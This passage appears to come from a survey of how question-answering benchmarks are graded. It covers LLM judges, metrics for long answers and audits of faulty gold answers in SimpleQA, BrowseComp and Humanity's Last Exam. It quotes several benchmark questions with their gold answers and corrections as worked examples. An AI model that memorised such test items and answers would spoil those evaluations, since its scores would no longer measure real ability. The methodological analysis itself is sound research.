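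Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models become more capable. Their results support this for size, since larger models without a reasoning stage did no better than smaller ones, but not for GPT-5, which lost at most 2.8 points, or the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may not escape the problem, but its evidence is indirect. Of the models tested, GPT-5.2 had the steepest fall in performance when asked to answer from its own knowledge despite a supplied text that contradicted it. That fall suggests that the text swayed the model, whereas a judge that rejects the gold answer is relying too much on its own knowledge.

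### Following or overriding the gold answer

Whether a judge should follow the gold answer even when it is wrong is a separate question. SimpleQA Verified includes a question about the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, with 33.7738 as the gold answer, which is the city's longitude. The latitude is about 14 degrees south, so a judge that follows the gold answer will fail every model that answers correctly. To pass those models, the judge would have to override the gold answer, which would mean correcting the benchmark.

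Some researchers let the judge use outside knowledge within limits. The prompt in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) includes a "world knowledge override" to be used sparingly. By contrast, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, occasionally used outside knowledge without being told it could.

The argument against letting a judge override gold answers is that the judge makes mistakes too. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have faults. A judge that wrongly overrode more than about 3% of the sound gold answers would do more harm than good, even if it caught every bad one. Its mistakes would also favour some systems over others. Models trained on similar text are likely to share misconceptions, and a judge that marks by its own knowledge will accept wrong answers from a model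 that shares its errors. Lee and colleagues randomly swapped gold answers in NQ-Open, and GPT-4.1 accepted 8.2% of the responses that gave the original answer and contradicted the swapped one. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade thirteen models, including GPT-4.1 itself. Their results don't show that it benefited, but their questions are obscure, so a judge may have few firm answers of its own.

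FactForm, a grader built by Feng and colleagues, gives full credit to any response that matches the gold answer, without checking whether the gold answer is true. If the response doesn't match, the judge consults a short factual note that a model compiled from Wikipedia using only the question, so the response cannot influence what the model looks up. The judge uses its own knowledge only if the note is inconclusive, and in that case the response can get at most three quarters of the credit. A false statement about what the question asks reduces the score to a quarter.

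FactForm withheld 8.2% of the credit due to correct answers, about half as much as the ordinary LLM judges, and gave 7.3% to wrong ones. Without the note, when the judge relied on its own knowledge, FactForm withheld 11.5%, still better than judges that saw only the gold set. This is evidence that letting a judge go beyond the gold answer helps, at least when it can do so only to accept a response that doesn't match.

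FactForm's gain came entirely from answers that the original benchmark labels had marked wrong. Among answers those labels had marked correct, a plain judge had an average error of 19.2%, against 24.4% for FactForm. Outside evidence adds little when the gold set is complete and current. FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer, and with a different judge model, GPT-6.1 Terra, its average error was no lower than that of the plain judges.

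### Scores that do not compare

Accuracy scores from an LLM judge can measure different things in two papers, even when the questions are the same. Verbose answers are the clearest case, because the judge's prompt has to specify how to treat the extra words. The judge in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) is prompted to accept a response if any part of it agrees with the correct answer, and to reject one that contradicts it. The verdicts below come from applying the written rules by hand to the question about Obama's children.

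| Response | SimpleQA, 2024 | Revision, 2025 | "Any part" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha, born in 1998 and 2003 (Sasha was born in 2001) | unclear | correct | correct |
| Malia and Sasha, or perhaps Malia and Jackie | incorrect | not attempted | correct |
| Malia | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | incorrect | incorrect | unclear |

The "any part" prompt suited its purpose, and its verdicts matched those of two human raters on 90.2% and 86.0% of responses. But the raters used the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement does not make the score comparable with a SimpleQA score. Benchmark designers also choose whether the judge sees the model's reasoning. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) removes it before grading so that a long chain of thought cannot obscure a short answer.

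Replacing the judge model can also change the score, and how much depends on the task. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses to factual questions, although its prompt had extra grades for partial and other answers, which its analysis excluded. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on a multiple-choice science test, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points for six of the seven models. Multiple-choice answers are easy to recognise, however. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that three judges agreed on 89.4% of verdicts about free-text answers, and that the default judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched human annotations 84% of the time.

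Disagreements between judges are most damaging when they run in one direction, because they don't cancel out. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) graded whether 500 answers respected a set of constraints, which produced about 1,190 verdicts, and repeated the grading with the same prompt and other judges. Replacing the original judge with GPT-5 changed 129 verdicts from "violated" to "applied" and 20 the other way. Replacing it with GPT-4.1-mini changed 195 and 16. These changes would raise the share of constraints counted as applied by about 9 and 15 points, respectively. The choice of judge moved the score by more than many published differences between systems, although these were not short factual questions.

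Some judges also do not always return a verdict. With the ordinary judge prompts that Feng and colleagues tested, GPT-6.1 Terra returned no verdict on 8% to 13% of answers, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored nearly all. An evaluator must either drop the unscored answers or count them as wrong, and the two choices give different accuracies.

Comparisons between systems are more reliable when the same judge grades all of them with the same prompt. Haas and colleagues did this for all thirteen models on both the original SimpleQA and their revision of it, instead of reusing OpenAI's older scores. Even then, a judge can grade one system's style more strictly than another's.

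## Grading answers that run to a paragraph or more

The graders described so far look for one name, date or number in the response. A question such as "Why are almost all boats white?" instead calls for a long-form answer, a paragraph or more of explanation. Two good explanations may share few words and even give different reasons.

### Comparing with a reference text

The boat question comes from ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question has about 12 user-written answers on average, all of which count as gold. Researchers used to score responses with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and converts its length into an F1 score. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested this metric by scoring texts that could not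 be good answers, along with the output of real systems and the gold answers themselves.

| Text scored as the answer | ROUGE-L (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| RAG, a system that searches Wikipedia and then writes | 16.1 |
| An answer to some other question, chosen at random | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another system that searches and writes | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest gold answer, scored against the other gold answers | 21.2 |
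| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |

Copying the question as the answer scored higher than both older systems. For a question about shielding electronics from solar flares, an unrelated answer about "fast lanes" scored 19.4, while a gold answer scored 18.6. Much of the score seems to come from length, common words and the forum's chatty style.

The new system also ranks above the gold answers in the table. But when volunteers compared its responses with the longest gold answer, they preferred the gold answer 68% of the time and the system's response 14% of the time, and called the rest ties.

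Metrics that compare meaning do little better. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, had experts choose the better of two answers and checked how often 12 kinds of metric made the same choice. ROUGE agreed with the experts 58% of the time and BERTScore 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Always choosing the longer answer agreed 68% of the time, and the best metric, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, 69%. The experts agreed with one another 80% of the time.

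### Asking people which answer is better

Krishna and colleagues' volunteers, mostly computer science students, found long answers hard to judge because they did not know many of the topics and an answer was often right in one place and contradictory in another. Xu, Song and colleagues therefore hired people with degrees in seven fields, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history.

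The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of 50 explanations of their choices. Crowdworkers in an earlier OpenAI project mentioned it in 20 of 50, and cared more about brevity and specific detail. One expert, comparing two answers about why men go bald on top, preferred the one that gave both a hormonal and an environmental cause, but added that both had left out genetics. Another reader might have chosen the answer with a single, clearer theory. Xu, Song and colleagues concluded that a single overall score for a long answer is not meaningful, because people weigh its qualities differently.

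Annotators still disagree when asked narrower questions. Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, asked crowdworkers whether a paragraph properly answered its question (kappa 0.51). Linguistics students then labelled the role of each sentence, such as summarising the answer, giving an example or adding background (kappa 0.44). The students often disagreed about whether a sentence was part of the answer or background to it, and agreed less on model-written paragraphs than on human-written ones. About half the sentences had a role other than answering the question, so a grader has to find the answer before judging it.

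Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, analysed crowdworkers' ratings of how completely an answer addressed a question about a news article. After reading all three, the workers rated the answer "complete" or chose one of three degrees of missing information. When the ratings were reduced to complete or incomplete, Fleiss's kappa was 0.328. Since 67% of the labels were "complete", this implies that two workers agreed on about 70% of the answers, compared with 56% expected by chance.

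The workers' written reasons show that some of the disagreement was about which label to use. Several workers noticed that one answer failed to mention that Sherpas might not return, but some called this minor missing information and others major. Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100 using fixed deductions. The new scores were closer to those of experts using the same deductions, but the workers agreed with one another no more than before.

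These studies used answers from models that are long out of date. The newest comparable study, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), tested tools that search the scientific literature and write a cited report, including OpenAI's Deep Research. Five experts ranked reports on computer science questions, three at a time, with two of them ranking each set. The two experts agreed on 55.0% of 600 pairs of reports.

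If only one expert saw a tie, that figure counts the pair as disagreeing. With half credit for such cases, agreement rises to 82.9%. Agreement also depends on the systems under test. Experts agreed more when Hwang and colleagues kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system. Low agreement may therefore mean that the reports were about equally good. But the experts did have different ideas of quality. One expert's rankings followed the reports' relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to citations.

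### Listing the facts a good answer needs

A more structured approach is to list the facts that a good answer should contain and count how many of them appear. TREC adopted this method in 2003 for questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" A pilot study by Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, sets out the steps:

1. An assessor reads all the systems' responses and writes a list of facts, called nuggets. Each must be small enough for a yes-or-no decision on whether a response contains it.
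2. The assessor marks the facts that any good answer must include as vital. The others are optional.
3. The assessor goes through each response and marks the facts it contains, whatever the wording.

The share of vital facts that a response contains is its recall:

recall = vital facts found / vital facts on the list

Recall alone would give full marks to a system that returned its whole document collection. Ideally, precision would be the share of a response's facts that are on the list, but assessors could not count the facts in a response. Voorhees asks how many there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". She used length instead, allowing 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each fact found:

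allowance = 100 × facts found, vital or optional

precision = 1 if length ≤ allowance; otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) / length

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets how much more recall matters than precision. The pilot used 5, and TREC later used 3. Optional facts raise the allowance but do not count towards recall, so including them neither raises nor lowers a response's score.

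For Christopher Reeve, the assessor listed three vital facts (actor, accident, treatment) and three optional ones, such as his activism on spinal cord injury. One system's response contained two vital facts and one optional fact in about 170 characters. The other two rows are invented for comparison.

| Response | Length | Recall | Allowance | Precision | F (β = 5) | F (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
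| The system's response | about 170 | 2/3 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| The same facts, padded out | 1,200 | 2/3 | 300 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The same facts and his treatment | 1,200 | 3/3 | 400 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Making the response seven times longer costs little, while adding one vital fact more than makes up for it.

The scoring was fairly stable in the pilot. Two assessors separately made lists for 25 questions and scored eight systems. The best system got 0.688 from one assessor and 0.757 from the other, but the assessors' rankings differed only in the order of two systems with almost equal scores. When the same assessors had simply given marks out of ten, they ordered four of the 28 pairs of systems differently.

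The equivalence problem reappears in step 3. The assessor apparently accepted "has become a spokesman for the cause" as a statement of Reeve's activism on spinal cord injury, although the phrase does not name the cause. Another assessor could reasonably have rejected it. A single assessor can also be inconsistent. Voorhees, *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, reports 13 pairs of entries with identical responses to the questions scored this way. In nine pairs, the assessor gave at least one response a different score the second time, and in one pair this happened on 12 of 64 questions. The average scores within a pair differed by no more than 0.012, because the inconsistencies mostly cancelled out.

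### Facts listed and matched by a language model

Writing a list by hand takes an assessor about two and a half hours per question. For the 2024 TREC track on systems that search a collection and then write an answer, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the work with GPT-4o:

1. A model picks out the documents related to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads them in turn and keeps updating a list of up to 30 facts of no more than 12 words each.
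3. It labels each fact vital or "okay" (optional), and the program keeps the top 20.
4. It reads each answer and marks every fact as supported, partly supported or not supported.

The main score is the share of vital facts that the answer fully supports, with no credit for partial support. The score has no precision term, though the track limits answers to 400 words.

To test the method, assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs TREC, scored 45 entries by hand. On 36 questions they edited a list that GPT-4o had drafted, and on 20 they wrote their own. Kendall's tau between the automatic and manual rankings of the entries was 0.887 with the edited lists and 0.727 with the handwritten ones. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) had earlier reported 0.783 on 21 questions. The figure for edited lists may be higher partly because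 assessors stayed close to the draft, though the smaller number of questions with handwritten lists also explains some of the gap.

Agreement was much weaker on single questions, with an average tau of 0.490 against the edited lists. The average rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o used the assessors' lists and did only the matching. The method can therefore rank systems over dozens of questions, but it is a poor way to judge a particular answer.

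One of the track's questions asks how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The tables below compare the same answer with five facts from each list to show how the list affects the score.

| Automatic list | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|
| Captured and sold slaves to Europeans (vital) | supported |
| Waged wars to capture more slaves (vital) | not supported |
| Exchanged slaves for firearms (vital) | partly supported |
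| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale (vital) | supported |
| Their trade increased slavery within Africa (okay) | partly supported |

| List edited by an assessor | Assessor's mark |
|---|---|
| Sold slaves to European traders (vital) | supported |
| Sold war captives (okay) | not supported |
| Sold criminals (okay) | not supported |
| Sold debtors (okay) | not supported |
| Their actions did lasting harm to Africa (okay) | not supported |

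On these facts alone, the answer scores 0.50 with the automatic list and 1.00 with the edited one. The assessor's vital fact is broader than GPT-4o's, and the assessor's five facts don't include firearms. Granularity, which determines whether "1980" can be accepted in place of "February 1980", here affects both which facts are listed and how finely they are divided.

In 2024, GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors about marking facts as fully rather than partly supported. Given the same edited lists, the assessors marked 35.6% of facts as supported and 6.6% as partly supported, while GPT-4o marked 27.2% and 18.7%.

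The difference reversed the following year. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a track that replaced short queries with requests several sentences long and used GPT-4.1 for the matching. Assessors edited the lists for 22 requests and matched 20 entries by hand. Using the same lists, GPT-4.1 gave all 20 entries a higher score than the assessors did, averaging 0.34 against 0.25. The assessors' top entry scored 0.39 with them and 0.48 with GPT-4.1, which ranked a different entry first. Upadhyay and colleagues still found that the rankings agreed strongly overall. However, scores from human and automatic matchers are not comparable, and the size and direction of the gap can change with the model and the task.

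The 2025 track also added a measure of coverage. Assessors group the facts by the part of the request they address, such as athletes' pay or business influence in a request about sport. A part counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its facts. The measure rewards breadth, but a single narrow fact can be enough to cover a broad part.

### Looking for short answers inside a long one

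Some long answers contain short ones that a program can check. ASQA, a dataset that Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues released in 2022, uses ambiguous questions from *AmbigQA*. Each question comes with a reworded version and a short answer for every interpretation. A good response is a paragraph that explains the ambiguity and answers the question under each interpretation.

One ASQA score is the share of the short answers that appear word for word in the paragraph. For another, a question-answering model answers each reworded question from the paragraph, and token F1 compares its answers with the gold ones. The rows below show how these scores differ on the two release dates of the first Harry Potter film, which the first row gives correctly. The verdicts assume that the reading model makes no mistakes.

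| Response | Short answers found | Reading model |
|---|---|---|
| Premiered on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November 2001 | 2 of 2 | both right |
| Premiered on 16 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 4 November 2001 | 2 of 2 | both wrong |
| Premiered on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas twelve days later | 1 of 2 | one right, one rejected |

Searching for the dates cannot detect that the second response has swapped them. The reading model can detect the swap, but token F1 still finds no shared words between "twelve days later" and "16 November 2001", even when both mean the same date. ASQA's overall score also includes ROUGE-L, which has the weaknesses that Krishna and colleagues found. The method works only where someone has already listed the readings and their answers, and Xu, Song and colleagues point out that many questions have no such list.

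### Checking the response claim by claim

FActScore, from 2023, needs no list of expected facts. It was designed for biographies written by language models and works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the response into short claims, each containing one piece of information.
2. A checker looks up each claim in a trusted source, such as the person's Wikipedia article, and decides whether the source supports it.
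3. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims.

An invented biography reads, "Christopher Reeve was an American actor born in New York in 1952. He played Superman in four films and won an Academy Award. A riding accident in 1995 left him paralysed." Only the Academy Award is false, but the score depends on how the model splits the text.

| Unit | Claims | Supported | Score |
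|---|---|---|---|
| Small facts ("born in New York", "born in 1952") | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Larger facts ("born in New York in 1952") | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Whole sentences | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

This is the counting problem that Voorhees's assessors found unworkable in 2003. A language model will always produce a count, but the count may change with a different model or prompt. Step 2 also requires matching, because the checker has to decide whether a source that describes Reeve falling off his horse supports a claim about a riding accident.

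The score is a form of precision, so it does not penalise omissions. The response "Christopher Reeve was an American actor" alone would score 1.00, higher than the full biography, but its recall on the TREC list would be 1/3, against 2/3 for the biography. A model can raise its claim-by-claim score by saying less and keeping to facts it is likely to get right.

Later versions add a term for quantity. The F1@K score, introduced with the LongFact benchmark in 2024, calculates recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, where K is the number of facts a reader is likely to want. With K = 10 and the finest split, the biography scores 0.84 and the single sentence 0.33. But any true claim counts towards K, so an answer with ten trivial facts about Reeve's schooling would get a perfect score even if it left out his accident.

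A related check compares claims with the sources the response cites. At TREC in 2025, assessors compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and gave 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision divides the total by the number of citations, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences. If an answer has three sentences, one fully supported, one partly supported and one without a citation, its precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5/3 = 0.50. Recall here is the share of the answer that has support, so this measure does not detect omissions either.

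Measured agreement between people and models also depends on which claims each grades. Hwang and colleagues first let experts choose five to eight central claims in each report, while the LLM judge chose its own. The two agreed on which report had better citations in 50% to 63% of comparisons. In a follow-up where both graded the same claims, agreement was 69% for citation recall and 75% for citation precision, and the judge was usually more lenient than the experts.

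### Rubrics written for each question

Most recent benchmarks for long reports use rubrics, which are lists of requirements that an LLM judge checks one by one. Some rubrics cover only content and work much like a list of nuggets. Others, such as those in DeepResearch Bench (2025), also cover organisation and other aspects of quality. ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark in Hwang and colleagues' study, uses content rubrics. Claude Opus 4 collects possible "ingredients" of a good answer and merges them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then measures the fraction that a report covers. The final score averages this fraction with the share of paragraphs that are relevant and the precision and recall of citations.

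Grading the baldness question requires judgement. Suppose the rubric gives one point for mentioning the hormone DHT and one for saying that baldness is largely inherited. The answer that the expert preferred says that the follicles on top of the head are more sensitive to DHT, which clearly earns the first point. That sensitivity is inherited, but the answer doesn't say so. A strict judge would give it 1 out of 2, while a judge that filled in the missing step could give it 2. The answer also names sun exposure as a cause, and a rubric of this kind has no penalty if that is wrong.

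Rubric scores match people's judgements only when people judge what the rubric measures. Hwang and colleagues had experts compare reports on questions near their own field, and later on questions the experts had written themselves. The table shows how often the automatic scores and the experts' judgements gave the same result, whether a winner or a tie.

| Automatic score | Experts' judgement | Questions near their field | Questions they wrote |
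|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric coverage | Overall preference | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| Rubric coverage | How well the report covered what they expected | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Average of all four scores | Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |

Coverage alone was a very poor predictor of which report an expert preferred, but a fair predictor of which one the expert thought more complete. Hwang and colleagues also conclude that LLM judges are closer to near-experts than to deep experts. The drop from 65.0% to 57.3% supports this, but the two figures come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, so chance could explain it. In the larger set of 600 comparisons, the average score matched the experts' preferences 51.6% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (55.0%). Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with other judges changed the result by only a few points, so a stronger judge is unlikely to fix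 the problem.

Graders can still disagree when a rubric is broken down into individual claims. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (October 2026), an evaluation of a research product, experts decided whether answers on medical topics stated particular claims. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.53, below the minimum of 0.667 that the researchers had set in advance. It ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure rests on just 16 claims. The experts disagreed mostly over whether an answer had stated a claim or failed to address it. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the experts slightly better than they agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.59 against 0.48. According to the paper, agreement with such a noisy panel doesn't show that the judge is better than the experts.

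## Audits and relabelling of benchmark answers

Even a perfect grader gives the wrong mark when the gold answer is wrong. To find out how often that happens, researchers audit benchmarks by checking their gold answers against the facts, usually after release. The error rates they report are hard to compare. *SALUS* (2026), a study of benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a database query, cites two audits of the same questions. One found errors in 6.91% and the other in 50.1%, because they used different methods and definitions of an error.

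### SimpleQA's error estimate

OpenAI tried to keep errors out of SimpleQA from the start. It paid people to browse the web and write short questions, each with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. Most questions also had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions where the two answers matched.

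A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and 94.4% of these answers matched the stored ones. OpenAI's staff read the 56 that did not. They attributed 28 to mistakes by the grader or the third person, and the other 28 to faults in the questions, such as ambiguity or websites that contradict one another. The error rate for the questions was therefore about 3%.

Because the sample was random, the figure applies to the whole benchmark and implies about 120 faulty questions. Given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%. The estimate is more likely too low than too high, because OpenAI examined only the disagreements. If all three people took their answer from the same incorrect web page, they agreed and the question passed.

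### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA down in stages to make SimpleQA Verified, and measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 after each one.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
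| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, answers other than numbers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numbers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Give numbers an acceptable range | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The stages that reduced the benchmark to 1,218 questions dealt with repetition and balance. For example, the original had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. These stages removed 72% of the questions but changed the score by only about a point.

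The next two stages dealt with the answers. Haas and colleagues used several models with web search, and the original source links, to look for conflicts. Where the answer was not a number, they removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources gave different answers, and corrected gold answers where they could. Where the answer was a number, a model that could run code compared the sources with the stored figure, allowing a 5% difference, and another 44 questions failed.

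The 145 removed questions are 12% of the 1,218, four times OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. Haas and colleagues had by then favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and such questions are more likely to be faulty. A conflict between sources also doesn't prove that the stored answer is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly every question, so its F1 is close to its accuracy. The published scores therefore imply that it had been marked correct on at least a third of the removed questions.

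The table counts the numeric questions under each of the range rules:

| Kind of number | Allowance | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, codes and plain data errors | outside the scheme | 16 |
| Counts up to 50, constants and other exact quantities | none | 89 |
| Most quantities from 51 to 10,000 | about 1% | 84 |
| Most quantities above 10,000 | about 5% | 12 |

One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 UN missions, agencies and programmes in 2019. The gold answer is 8,282 and the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365, about 1% either way, so a response of 8,333 now passes. For an Indian chief justice's tenure of 1 year and 161 days, the range is one day either way. The scheme leaves some room for judgement. For the distance of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour, the gold answer is 105 km and the range is 103 to 107 km, about 2% either way. Haas and colleagues show a response of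 103 km as newly correct, but it would have failed under a strict 1% rule.

Accepting figures within a range raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points, or about 20 questions. Only 96 questions have a percentage allowance, so the grade seems to have changed on roughly one in five of them. A range is fair when good sources give slightly different figures, but when they all give the same figure, it credits a model for a slightly wrong answer.

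In the last stage, Haas and colleagues discarded 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly, to leave more room for improvement. The fall in the score from 58.4% to 55.6% is almost exactly what removing 73 correct answers would produce.

Some errors remain, including the gold answer for Lilongwe's latitude, which is still the city's longitude, now with an acceptable range around it. Haas and colleagues also report that models with search tools score almost perfectly on the benchmark. This is good evidence that most gold answers match information on the web, but it can't reveal errors that also appear there.

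### Search benchmarks with one hidden answer

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that take a long web search to solve, each with one short answer. A question writer can confirm that the intended answer fits every clue, but can hardly prove that no other answer does.

*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a November report on two search agents, lists eight BrowseComp questions whose gold answers caused trouble during grading. Two gold answers are misspelt: "Arumah Oteh" should be Arunma Oteh, and "Masata Kato" should be Masato Kato. Five others are correct but differ in form from an equally good response, such as "La Estrella" for a building whose fuller name is Altos de la Estrella. An ordinary LLM judge should accept most of these variants.

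The eighth question has two answers. It asks for an actor who meets these conditions:

- His father was born between 1920 and 1930 and married between 1940 and 1950.
- He was born between 1950 and 1960.
- He went to a school founded between 1940 and 1950.
- He married between 1975 and 1985 and had two children as of 2023.

The gold answer is the Indian actor Rishi Kapoor. Chen and colleagues found that the American actor Matthew Modine also fits, since he attended the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, founded in 1949, and the question doesn't specify the kind of school. The clues are broad enough that a third actor might fit too.

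Chen and colleagues counted Modine and all the other variants as correct when scoring their agents. The eight questions make up 0.6% of the benchmark, so this added at most 0.6 points to the larger agent's 80.49%. However, they took most rivals' scores from reports by the developers, who may have graded these questions differently. The three highest-scoring closed models in their comparison, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, differ by less than 0.6 points, with scores between 84.3% and 84.7%. The list gives no error rate for BrowseComp, because Chen and colleagues noticed the problems while grading and did not check every gold answer.

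Others have found more serious faults. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a version of the benchmark that uses a fixed collection of documents, describes a question about a book whose author supposedly returned to acting later, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name. This version also contains errors. For *FineVerify* (2026), a program flagged suspicious cases among 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and two researchers inspected each flagged case separately. They agreed that ten were errors. At least 5% of the 200 questions therefore have errors, and the true rate could be higher because nobody checked the questions that the program passed.

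The Chinese benchmark *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) went through a similar check before release. Several AI agents answered 404 difficult questions, and annotators checked whether any answer other than the intended one met all the conditions. They removed 115 questions (28%), leaving 289. The human writers had failed to ensure a single answer to the removed questions, even though colleagues had already checked the questions with ordinary search engines.

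*OWL* (2025) classifies one agent's failures on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants, and attributes 9.62% of them to ambiguous language or questions. This is weak evidence about the gold answers, because the study did not check the benchmark.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects. As Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, describe, they kept only questions that leading models failed, had experts review them and invited the public to report errors. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then re-examined the whole set:

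1. Outside experts judged each question, its gold answer and the reference solution.
2. Several models tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the gold answer.
3. Internal experts weighed this evidence and passed a question only if they found no problem with either the question or the answer.
4. Two expert teams separately proposed repairs for the faulty questions that seemed fixable, and internal experts chose or combined the repairs.

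Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain, mostly because it lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them.

It would be wrong to conclude that 46% of the gold answers had errors, because some repairs affected only the reference solution, which scoring ignores. The published scores allow a better estimate. If only the altered questions change a model's score, then:

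gain on the full set = share of questions altered × gain on the altered questions

For GPT-5.2, this gives a share of 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%. The share is also 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Zhai and colleagues therefore seem to have changed the wording or the gold answer of about a quarter of the questions. Some of those changes only fixed notation, so the share of questions with a wrong gold answer is lower.

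| Model | Original, all questions | Revised, all questions | Original, altered questions | Revised, altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

(The scores cover only questions without images.)

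Correcting a gold answer can take considerable judgement. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asked what fraction of the words the second model should accept when both are the same model. The gold answer was "less than 1", because different GPU routines round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. The old answer was reasonable for real hardware, and part of the problem was that the question didn't say whether it meant theory or real hardware.

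### Choosing which answers to check

Few teams can check every gold answer. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* covers a set small enough for the researchers to check every answer by hand. A random sample is the next best way to estimate an overall error rate.

Sampling at random within each category ensures that rare types of question are included. *VersionRAG* (2025), which tests systems on software documentation that changes between versions, drew ten questions from each of six categories in two subject areas. Two annotators judged the 120 gold answers and found two wrong and two partly correct. Rare categories are over-represented in such a sample, so each category's error rate has to count in proportion to its size:

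overall error rate = sum over categories of (category's share of the benchmark × error rate in its sample)

Random samples are inefficient when the aim is to find and correct as many errors as possible. At an error rate of 3%, a checker reads about 32 sound answers for every bad one. Many researchers therefore use models to pick out questions whose answers may be wrong.

The simplest sign of a faulty gold answer is that models agree on a different one. For *Physics* (2025), a set of university problems, researchers took 168 cases in which two models gave the same "wrong" answer. They could check 157 of these and confirmed six errors. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, searched cybersecurity benchmarks for questions on which most of their ten models disagreed with the gold answer. An automatic checker with web search examined 998 of these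 questions, confirmed 238 errors, upheld the gold answer in 653 cases and left the rest unsettled. Berriche and colleagues warn that 23.8% is the method's precision, meaning the share of flagged questions that are faulty, not the benchmarks' error rate.

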